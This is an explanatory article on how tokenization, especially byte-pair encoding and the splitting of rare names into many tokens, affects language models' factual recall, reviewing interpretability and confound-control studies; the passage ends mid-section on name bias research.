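# How tokenization affects factual reliability and behavior in language models

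## How text is cut into tokens

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It computes with numbers, so a separate and much simpler program, the tokenizer, converts text to numbers on the way in and numbers back to text on the way out. Tokenization cuts text into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, called the vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (Pickled ML, 2026) gives an example from the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which 290 stands for " the" and 6602 for " token", leading spaces included. The model therefore receives " the token" as the numbers 290 and 6602 rather than as letters.

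Researchers have looked to tokenization to explain factual errors, arithmetic mistakes, misspellings and safety filters that miss harmful content. Tokenization may also affect calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident in its answers, about 80 percent of them are correct. Some of these problems are only embarrassing, but others are alignment-relevant, meaning that they weaken a model's honesty, its refusal of harmful requests, human oversight of it, or its developers' ability to correct it.

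### From token to embedding

A token's number only identifies a row in a table inside the model. The table has one row for each vocabulary entry, and each row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) describes a very small example with a vocabulary of 65 characters, and so 65 rows. The token's number selects a row, which goes into the rest of the network, and training gradually adjusts the numbers in that row. Production tables are far bigger. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, or about 1.27 billion numbers in the input table alone.

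The choice of tokens determines what a model has to learn separately. If a tokenizer cuts "dogs" into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but must combine it with a plural ending (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., *TokSuite*, 2025). If "dogs" is a single token, the model doesn't have to combine the two parts, but it has another embedding to learn.

Machine translation systems used to work with fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and had trouble with any word not on the list. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) reports that, in a sample of 100 German words from outside the 50,000 most common in its data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A human translator can often work out an unfamiliar word from its parts or copy it unchanged, but a system that represents each word as a single number can't do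 either.

Using single letters as tokens would eliminate unknown words but make every text much longer. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, so a letter-by-letter model would have about four times as many units to process. Radford, Wu and colleagues also tried models that work on raw bytes when they built GPT-2, and they report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that these were worse at prediction than word-level models. Word pieces are a compromise between single letters and whole words, and byte-level models are still the exception.

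### Byte-pair encoding by hand

The most common way to choose the tokens is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted from a 1994 compression algorithm. Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026) write in *Faster Superword Tokenization* that virtually all current large language models use it. BPE starts with single characters, counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance.

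Sennrich and colleagues' demonstration program uses a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (The program also adds an end-of-word marker, omitted here because it doesn't affect the idea.) The pair e–s occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pair s–t also has a count of 9. The pair w–e, from "newest" and "lower", has 8, and l–o and o–w have 7 each. When pairs tie, the program chooses the first one it found.

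| Merge | Pair joined | Count | Corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The pair w–e starts with a count of 8, close to the highest, but the first merge reduces it to 2 because the e in "newest" becomes part of "es". BPE never revisits earlier merges to test whether another order would have been better. After four merges the vocabulary has 14 entries: the ten letters of the corpus and "es", "est", "lo" and "low".

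To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" was not in the corpus, yet it becomes two sensible pieces, [low, est]. The surname Winslow (in lower case, since the toy corpus has no capitals) becomes five tokens, [w, i, n, s, low], because the first two merges don't apply and the last two build "low". That last token is the adjective "low", which is unrelated to the name. A real vocabulary would split this name better, but less familiar names still break into pieces that are in the vocabulary because they were frequent elsewhere.

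### Spaces, digits and rare characters

Real tokenizers split the text before they merge anything, usually with a pattern-matching rule, and no token may cross the resulting boundaries. Radford and colleagues used such a rule because BPE otherwise created separate vocabulary entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". In most tokenizers, the rule also prevents "New York" from being one token, however often it occurs.

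OpenAI's GPT-4o first splits text into chunks using a rule that Schmidt and colleagues describe branch by branch. The rule attaches a space to the word after it, so " Hello world" becomes " Hello" and " world". It cuts " camelCase" before the capital C. It groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, whereas Qwen3.8 gives every digit its own token. After BPE runs, between 75 and 90 percent of these chunks end up as a single token, and the rest are split into several.

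The same name can be tokenized differently depending on its capitals and whether a space precedes it. " Paris", "Paris" and "paris" are three different strings of bytes, each with its own count in the sample text. The merges depend on these counts, so each string may have its own token, or one of them may be split into pieces. The software developer Simon Willison looked up "David" in an OpenAI vocabulary and found it at number 3271 with a leading space and at 11006 without. Each has its own row in the embedding table, so the model has to learn from text that both refer to the same name.

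GPT-2 and many later models run BPE on bytes instead of characters so that they can encode any text, including rare characters. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, writes an English letter as one byte and most other characters as two, three or four. Byte-level BPE therefore starts with 256 tokens, whereas a token for every Unicode character would have required more than 130,000 before the first merge. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes this from byte fallback in the narrower sense, where ordinary tokens must consist of complete characters and a spare set of byte tokens encodes whatever has no token. Google's older T5 uses neither method, so its tokenizer cannot represent a curly brace, which makes the model a poor choice for much computer code.

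In either design, one unfamiliar character can take several tokens. How often that happens depends on which scripts the vocabulary covers. For Qwen3.8, Zhang and colleagues found that these leftover bytes make up 0.003 percent of tokens in Russian web text, 0.44 percent in Chinese and 45 percent in Amharic.

### One text, many tokenizations

The tokenizer always turns a given text into the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization. The vocabulary nearly always allows other sequences that spell the same text, called non-canonical tokenizations. With the 14 toy tokens, the canonical tokenization of "lowest" is [low, est], but [lo, w, est], [low, es, t] and [l, o, w, e, s, t] also spell the word. There are three ways to write "low" and three ways to write "est", so "lowest" has 3 × 3 = 9 tokenizations. Two such words in a row have 81, and ten have about 3.5 billion. Each added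 word multiplies the total, so the number grows exponentially with length.

Real vocabularies also allow many tokenizations of the same text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" for Meta's Llama 2, whose canonical choice is [Tok, ens]. They counted more than 10^267 for the paper's abstract.

The canonical token sequence for a text is the one the merge order produces, which is not necessarily the most natural or the most probable. For " tongueless", Geh and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model gave a probability of 0.518 to the non-canonical [ tongue, less] and 0.474 to the canonical sequence. Such cases are uncommon in ordinary English, where the canonical sequence usually has nearly all the probability. Models are trained almost entirely on canonical sequences, because the tokenizer also prepares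 the training text, but they can still write non-canonical ones. A fair share of long generated texts contain some, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

Fragmentation is how finely a tokenizer cuts a text. It is usually measured in tokens per word, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) averages this over whole languages. For a single name, a count of tokens is enough. In the toy vocabulary, "low" is 1 token, "newest" is 4 and "winslow" is 5. Fragmentation depends on both the text and the tokenizer. When Anthropic changed tokenizers for Claude Opus 4.7, it warned in an announcement quoted by Willison that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens.

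### Rare names are also the finely cut ones

BPE assigns tokens by frequency, so it splits rare words into more pieces. *Unpacking Tokenization* (2024) measured this for English and Turkish by plotting tokens per word against each word's frequency in three million documents. Tokenizers built from less data were more sensitive to rarity. But models also do worse on rare names because fewer training documents mention them, regardless of how the names are split. This makes it hard to blame splitting for a model's mistakes. Rarity can cause both, so they can occur together even if splitting does no harm.

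A hypothetical example shows how much the frequency of names can make tokenization appear to affect accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions about common names correctly and 40 percent about rare ones, however the tokenizer cuts them. The test has equal numbers of both, and 80 percent of the common names are single tokens, while 80 percent of the rare names are split. Accuracy is then 80 percent on single-token names and 50 percent on split ones, but the 30-point gap is entirely due to how common the names are.

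The obvious remedy is to adjust for frequency, but that requires a good measure of frequency. Some studies have used an entity's number of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, as a stand-in. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared those counts with how often the same entities occur in Dolma, a training corpus, and found a correlation of only 0.291. Adjusting for Wikidata counts therefore leaves most of the confounding in place. Token count is not a good substitute either. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (2024) found that the number of search-engine hits was a better guide to an entity's rarity than the number of tokens. That result is mildly encouraging because it means that some common names are split and some rare ones are whole, so a study can compare them to separate the effects of fragmentation and rarity. The text used to build the vocabulary may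 also differ from the model's training text. This is one way glitch tokens arise, which are vocabulary entries that make a model fail at tasks as simple as repeating them.

The cleanest way to control for a word's rarity is to keep the text the same and change only how it is split into tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions in the tokenizer's standard (canonical) segmentation and in non-canonical ones, where " cat" might be split into a space, "c" and "at". The letters, the meaning and the number of training documents about cats all stay the same, so any change in the answer must come from the segmentation. However, training data rarely contains such sequences, so part of any drop in performance may occur because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the pieces are smaller. The test also cannot show how the model would have performed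 if it had learned the word in pieces from the beginning.

Matching on frequency comes closer to answering that second question. Studies of frequency can also control for length. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), a study of how models process rarer words, repeated its experiments using only words exactly two tokens long, and the results held. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared tokens from different frequency bands and matched them for length in characters, because rare tokens also tend to be longer and more often capitalized.

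*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison within BPE itself. The algorithm adds tokens in order and stops at an arbitrary vocabulary size, such as 32,000. The last few strings added and the first few left out are about equally common, but only the added ones have their own tokens. Giving a string near the cutoff its own token raised the probability models assigned to it by a factor of about 2.7 in models with 850 million parameters, and by up to 17 in small ones. This is good evidence that segmentation has an effect of its own, but the study covers only strings near the cutoff and measures the probability of text, not the truth of answers.

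In the most expensive design, researchers train otherwise matched models with different tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14, each with about a billion parameters, on the same mixture of data and with the same starting values. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. They found that changing the tokenizer affected how well a model predicts text more than changing the random seed did, in all 31 languages they trained on. The amount of training text also varied in both studies, because both teams fixed the number of tokens or training steps, and a tokenizer that makes fewer pieces gets through more text within that limit. In the 14-model set, 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues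 trained four more models on equal amounts of text to check that this difference did not explain their results. Nobody has run the same experiment at the size of a leading commercial model.

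## How a model recalls a fact about a name made of several tokens

When a tokenizer splits a name, the model receives several embeddings, and often none of them is closely related to the thing named. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "The Space Needle" into [The, Space, Need, le], and the last token is a fragment that could end many words. Yet if the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model continues with "Seattle". To do this, it has to combine the pieces, retrieve what it learned about the tower in training, and move the right detail to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word.

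GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, called the token's hidden state, which starts out as the token's embedding. The states then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest version of GPT-2, and each layer adds two things:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Information moves between tokens only through attention, which gives each token access to the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, works on each token's state separately. At "Space", nothing in the input shows whether "Needle", "Station" or "Jam" will follow, so the model can't yet add anything about Seattle. The name is complete only at "le", the last token of "Needle".

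Since 2022, researchers have developed a rough account of what happens next. In the first few layers, attention carries information about the earlier pieces of the name to "le", where MLPs combine the pieces and add facts about the Space Needle. Attention in later layers then copies "Seattle" from "le" to "of", the last token of the prompt.

### Causal tracing

The first strong evidence that the last token of a name matters came from a method called causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran each prompt three times. They saved every hidden state from a normal run. In the second run they added random noise to the embeddings of the name, which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third they added the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there. The importance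 of that state is the probability it restores:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the state at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP's contribution at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

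Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and retrieve them at the last token of the name, and they used this finding to rewrite individual facts by changing one MLP's weights. But a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues found that changing weights elsewhere in the model can also change a fact. Causal tracing shows which states the answer passes through, but it is much weaker evidence about which weights hold the fact.

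### What gathers at the last token

Causal tracing also doesn't show what the state at "le" contains. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined what such states contain by applying a model's last step, which converts a state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, to states from earlier layers. At the end of "Iron Man", GPT-2's state in layer 40 gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

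To measure this more widely, Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each name, left out common words and fragments, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. At the name's last token, this share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. The average of the name's token embeddings scored only 4.1 percent in GPT-2, so most of the information can't come from the tokens themselves. They call the addition of this information subject enrichment. It depends mainly on the early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive layers of them at the last token cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

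Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the name, a few layers at a time, lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words in the prompt, which specify the fact wanted, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent and had its greatest effect in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to bring "is in the city of" to the end of the prompt first and then retrieve "Seattle". In 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top-ranked word in some attention layer's contribution at the end of the prompt. The same word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own state, so attention must be selecting the requested detail from many others.

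Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the models answered correctly, about 1,200 for each of two models. Their account therefore describes successful recall and doesn't show how often wrong answers come from a failure at one of these steps.

### Joining the pieces

MLPs can add facts about a name only after information from its tokens has been combined at one position. For example, many people are called "Michael" or "Jordan", so neither name alone is enough to identify the sport as basketball. Research cited in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model finds the sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes. Attention in the first two layers brought the first name to the surname, and the MLPs in the next five layers looked up the sport. The researchers could then read the sport from the surname's state,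 but they couldn't work out how the MLPs do the lookup. They suspect that it amounts to a huge table with no simpler structure.

Feucht and colleagues looked for signs that two Llama models combine the tokens of a name into a single representation. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify from a hidden state the token at that position and the tokens just before it. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, even for the token itself. Accuracy also fell this way at the last token of split words such as "intermittent", but not at other tokens. The model may be overwriting information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name or word. This evidence is indirect because a linear probe can only find information stored in a simple form. They also tested only entities the models had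 learned about, so the result may not hold for obscure people or invented towns.

A more direct test is to take the state at the last piece and see whether the model can recover the whole word from it. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) put such states into a prompt that asked Llama 2 to repeat a word, using each state in place of an ordinary embedding. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word 64 percent of the time, although it had never received anything like them as input. For 77.4 percent of words, it succeeded with a state from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues infer that models have an "inner lexicon" of whole words that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. The other 22.6 percent of words may be missing from this lexicon, or the test may have failed to detect them.

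Their experiment with capital cities links joining a name's tokens to recalling a fact about it. They took countries whose names are single tokens, split each name in two and asked for the capital. Llama 2 got 88 percent right, compared with 95 percent for the unsplit names. They then deleted the MLP contributions that matched the whole country name, which occurred in about 5 percent of layers, and accuracy fell to 41 percent. Deleting the same number of contributions at random lowered it to 74 percent. This is good evidence that the model needs to rebuild the name to recall the fact.

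*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the newest and most detailed account of how a model joins tokens. Busigin and Pinter took words that have their own token, split them artificially, and compared the state at the last piece with the state for the intact word. They scored the match by cosine similarity, where 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The split [po, or] scored 0.91 against "poor", but [err, or] scored only 0.48 against "error". Since both splits end in the same piece, the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output for "poor" into the run for "error", the state moved toward "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs in Llama 2, copying this output in the second layer closed 53 percent of the gap on average.

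Pairs that share their first piece gave the opposite result. The split [fo, lder] worked and [fo, od] did not, and copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, whereas copying the MLP output closed 53 percent. Attention thus carries the identity of the previous piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The same division appeared in all twelve models tested. In Llama 2, which has 32 layers, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, so extra pieces require few additional layers.

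Busigin and Pinter also disagree with Kaplan and colleagues' description of the MLP as retrieving a stored word. If the MLP looked up an entry, one would expect the word to appear once the MLP's output passed some threshold. Busigin and Pinter gradually increased that output and found no threshold. The match with the intact word improved smoothly up to the normal setting and then got worse.

### Differences between model families

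Most of the early work on factual recall used GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing and related tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, the early MLPs at the name's last token had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had an unusually large effect, which in the smaller models was larger than that of the MLPs.

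Their tests give partly conflicting results about how much this matters. In one, they restored the name's state but left a single influential component corrupted. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the restored effect by 84 percent when the component was an MLP layer and by only 8 percent when it was an attention layer. But when they switched off attention in five early layers at once, the model produced far fewer words related to the name. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked, which is plausible. Still, the MLPs matter in Qwen, and the evidence doesn't establish that it stores its facts in attention layers. One of the Llama models also depended heavily on early attention, so the difference doesn't follow model family neatly.

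Attention also joins the pieces of a name, so Qwen might only appear different because its names need joining. Choe and colleagues checked this with 100 sentences whose subjects are single tokens, and Qwen's early attention still stood out. But they report only causal tracing for these sentences, so joining could still explain part of the effect of switching attention off. They also compared the models' MLP sizes, attention designs and vocabulary sizes, and none explained the difference.

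In every model Choe and colleagues tried, the token right after the name had a larger effect when the name was a single token than when it had several. In a prompt beginning "Paris is", for example, some of the processing would happen at "is" instead of "Paris". They suggest that a one-token name gives the model too few positions to build up information, so it continues on the next word. That explanation is untested, but the result means that looking only at the last token of a name can miss part of how the model recalls a fact.

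### Where recall can break

An unfamiliar split can stop a model from combining the pieces into one word. Busigin and Pinter showed this for ordinary words. After [ad, vanced], Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. After [advance, d], which a person would probably find the more sensible split, it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Among the fifth of splits that the model joined best, its top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent among the fifth it joined worst.

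The capital-city experiment shows a smaller effect of the same kind for country names, but the effect is only inferred for rare names. Busigin and Pinter had to leave out names that always take several tokens because these have no single-token version to compare against. They also split names artificially, whereas a rare name normally appears in its canonical tokenization.

A last piece shared by many names could cause a different error. If too little information from the earlier pieces reaches "Jordan", the state there may stay close to what "Jordan" most often means, and the model could answer with a fact about a more famous Jordan. The results for "poor" and "error" show that joining can succeed or fail with the same last piece. But none of these experiments traced a wrong fact about one person to a namesake, so this kind of mix-up is an inference. The risk should be lower when the earlier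 pieces already identify the name. Feucht and colleagues point out that [The, E, iff] may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower before "el" and "Tower" arrive.

A model doesn't have to combine tokens to represent a single-token name, but all of the name's meanings share one embedding. "Jordan" may be a country or a person, and in "Jordan borders" or "Jordan scored" the second word shows which. The model's state at "Jordan" can't use that word, so the model has to resolve the meaning at later tokens. This follows from how transformers work, but the claim that it causes many factual errors is an inference. The larger role that Choe and colleagues found for the token after a one-token name fits this inference, although they did not set out to test ambiguous names.

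A model that fails to join a name's tokens could say that it doesn't know instead of giving a false answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns in hidden states that indicate whether a model recognizes an entity and can recall facts about it. A bad split might weaken that signal for a familiar name, so that the model says it doesn't know a fact it has stored. This is speculation, but it could be tested. Busigin and Pinter's probe can already distinguish well-joined from badly joined words in the early layers. Given one of each, it ranks the well-joined word higher about 94 percent of the time.

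### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but could not retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions without that text, two in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at that venue. The model answers each question eight times and must be right more than half the time.

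GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Most of their errors were therefore failures to reach something they had stored. The gap was widest for rare facts, as the results for GPT-5 show:

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled directly | Stored facts recalled with reasoning |
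|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed fifth | 98.4% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| Least-viewed fifth | 90.7% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Models built to reason before answering used reasoning to recover 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they could not recall directly. They recovered only around 5 to 15 percent of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts and only occasionally lets them work out or guess an answer. The figures for storage may be somewhat too high because a long passage from the article can contain hints, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a model could guess. The figures also apply only to Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor as training data.

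These results fit the idea that a model can fail to recall a stored fact because it combined the name's tokens badly. A model given the article gets many more clues than the name alone provides, and the gap is widest for rare facts, whose names are more likely to be split. But Calderon and colleagues did not vary the tokenization, so rarity alone could explain the wider gap. One of their results suggests a cause other than tokenization. GPT-5 answered 74 percent of the reverse questions about stored facts and 83 percent of the direct ones. When given four possible answers, it got 91 percent of the reverse questions right and 86 percent of the direct ones. The name in the question is the same in both formats, so for many of these facts the model must have read it well enough to recognize the answer, even though it couldn't produce the answer unaided.

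## Whether splitting a name into more tokens lowers accuracy

Models make more mistakes about names that their tokenizers split, but those names also tend to be rare, and rarity also causes mistakes. The weakest attempts to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity compare questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong. Better attempts change the name but keep the fact the same, and the best keep the spelling the same and change only the tokens.

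### Scoring how badly a text is split

Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, tested whether models fail more often on text that contains badly split words. They defined four scores, called tokenization penalties, and the one that worked best was the contextual penalty. For a word w that the tokenizer cuts into k tokens, it is

CP(w) = (weight of w ÷ k) × Σ [1 − P(token | all earlier text)]

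where the sum runs over the word's k tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to each one as it predicts the text from left to right. The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for everything else, including proper names. A single-token word has no penalty, however surprising it is.

Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5, for example, splits "Helsinki" into [Hels, ink, i], and the penalty is 0.404. The penalty would be about the same if "Hels" had a probability near 0 and the other two tokens each had a probability of 0.9, since (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.4.

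Pawar and colleagues ran four models of up to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets and compared the penalties for inputs each model handled correctly with those for inputs it got wrong. In the two best versions of the test, which scored each input by its worst word or its three worst, the penalties were significantly higher for wrong answers in 17 of the 28 pairs of dataset and model. Chance alone would produce one or two. Counting the split words instead gave a significant result in 12 pairs.

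The dataset closest to factual recall has 2,879 geography questions, which the models answered from memory. The effect was strong for Phi, Mistral and Qwen (p < 0.001). For Llama, it was not significant at the 5 percent level in the main test (p = 0.207 for the worst word and 0.078 for the three worst), but it was in a second test that makes fewer assumptions about the data. Llama's result reversed when the score was just the number of split words, as the questions it answered correctly contained more split words than the ones it got wrong.

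The contextual penalty depends partly on how improbable the text is under the model, so a rare name gets a high score both because the tokenizer splits it and because it seldom appears in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, all four models named the wrong country for the Raysko Praskalo waterfall, which is in Bulgaria, but correctly placed Helsinki in Finland, although two of them split "Helsinki". Helsinki is a national capital and far more texts mention it, which could also explain the difference. A proper name has a weight of 1, so its penalty can't exceed 1. Phi's penalty of 1.72 for the waterfall question therefore probably comes from the ordinary word "waterfall", which its tokenizer also splits.

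Perplexity, which measures how improbable a whole text is under a model whether or not its words are split, tracks wrong answers about as well as splitting does. On the geography questions, it was significantly higher for wrong answers in all four models, including Llama. These results are therefore what one would expect if rarity caused most of the errors and splitting caused few or none. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation and describe bad tokenization as "a weak cause" of errors, which seems fair. Their p-values show that a difference exists but do not measure how many errors splitting would account for.

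### Asking about the same thing under another name

Another approach is to keep the fact fixed and change only the surface form, the exact spelling used for something. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for this called RedirectQA. It uses Wikipedia's redirects, such as the one from "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. The dataset has 14,672 facts, each with a question that uses the article's title and at least one that uses another name for the same subject.

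Across 13 models, changing the name used in a question often changed whether the answer was right. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Another name sometimes works better than the article title. Pythia said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II.

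The clearest numbers come from a pilot study that tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs of questions. Each pair asked about the same subject, once by its article title and once by another name. The model answered only one of the two questions correctly in 23.7 percent of the pairs. The counts imply that it was right 49 percent of the time with the title and 34 percent with the other name. About 40 percent of the answers that were right with the title became wrong with the other name.

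Little of the 15-point loss seems to come from the number of tokens. Nishida and colleagues did not report token counts, but they sorted the alternative names by type. Small spelling changes, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", changed the outcome least, even though this group includes different capitals and missing accents, which can alter the tokens considerably. Pseudonyms, abbreviations and other very different names did more harm, and initials were especially hard. "NYT" has three letters and so takes at most three tokens, while "The New York Times" takes at least four in any tokenizer that doesn't merge across spaces. If extra tokens were the main obstacle, the initials should have been easier.

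A simpler explanation is that the model often doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing. When Nishida and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on this, it scored 52 percent, and guessing would score 50. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the model scored about the same on that test for initials and long versions of names, but its factual answers were much less consistent for initials.

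RedirectQA also provides better evidence about rarity than most studies because ten of the models have public training data. Nishida and colleagues counted how often that data mentions each subject under any name (entity frequency) and under the exact name in the question (surface frequency), using software that links mentions in text to Wikipedia articles. They then calculated partial correlations, which show how closely each frequency tracks accuracy after controlling for the other.

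| Name used in the question | Entity frequency and accuracy, surface frequency held fixed | Surface frequency and accuracy, entity frequency held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Article title | 0.10 to 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.01 |
| Other name | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.11 |

The ranges cover the ten models. For article titles, how often the exact name appeared had almost no positive connection with accuracy once entity frequency was held fixed. This suggests that what a model learns about a person under one name helps it answer questions that use another name.

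The result matters for tokenization because BPE splits a name based on how often its exact spelling appears, regardless of whether "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" are the same person. If splitting greatly limited recall, models should recall more about names with common spellings, even among subjects that the training text mentions equally often. Article titles with common spellings showed no such advantage. For other names, there is a small association between spelling frequency and recall. Splitting could explain some of it, but so could a weak link in the model between the alias and the person.

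This evidence is indirect. Only about 4,300 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name had usable counts for both frequencies, and the linking software makes mistakes. The number of linked mentions also differs from the number of times a string occurs, since "Jordan" may be a country in one text and a surname in another. Still, the evidence makes it less likely that splitting well-known names has a large effect on accuracy.

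### When a single token is worse

In Arabic, models can do worse on single-token names than on names split into several tokens. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) gave models short texts, mostly from posts on X, and asked them to pick out the place, dish or person mentioned. Accuracy on Arab place names was lowest when the name was a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word, and improved when the tokenizer split the name into several.

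The name of the Arab dish makloube, for example, is also the Arabic adjective for "flipped". In the paper's illustration, a model finds the dish in the English version of a text but misses it in the Arabic one. Among the most frequently mentioned Arab places, models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70 percent on names that are also ordinary words, while most models scored near 90 percent on the other names. The same difficulty arises with "Jordan" in English, where one embedding has to represent both the country and the person.

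Naous and Xu also found that accuracy on one-token names fell in the models with the largest Arabic vocabularies. They suggest that a larger vocabulary worsens this problem by giving more common words their own token. This is plausible, but they did not compare different ways of splitting the same name. One-token names are also the most common and most ambiguous strings, so ambiguity might cause the errors however the names are split. The models with large vocabularies also differ from the others in many ways, including size and training data.

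The task was also easier than recall in one respect, because the answer was in the text and the model only had to recognize it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can remember facts about a one-token name. It does show that adjusting for frequency is difficult, because accuracy did not always rise with frequency. Accuracy was best for names that occurred between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large collection of web text, and it dropped sharply in Arabic for names that occurred more than a million times. Researchers who assume that accuracy always rises with frequency would expect too much accuracy on these very common names and might wrongly attribute the shortfall to tokenization.

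Working in English, An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the number of tokens in a first name from the race, ethnicity and gender associated with it. These are correlated because white men's names are the most common in training text and so the most likely to be single tokens. An and Rudinger grouped 686 names by token count, race or ethnicity, and gender, so that they could compare, for instance, one-token and three-token names typical of Black women.

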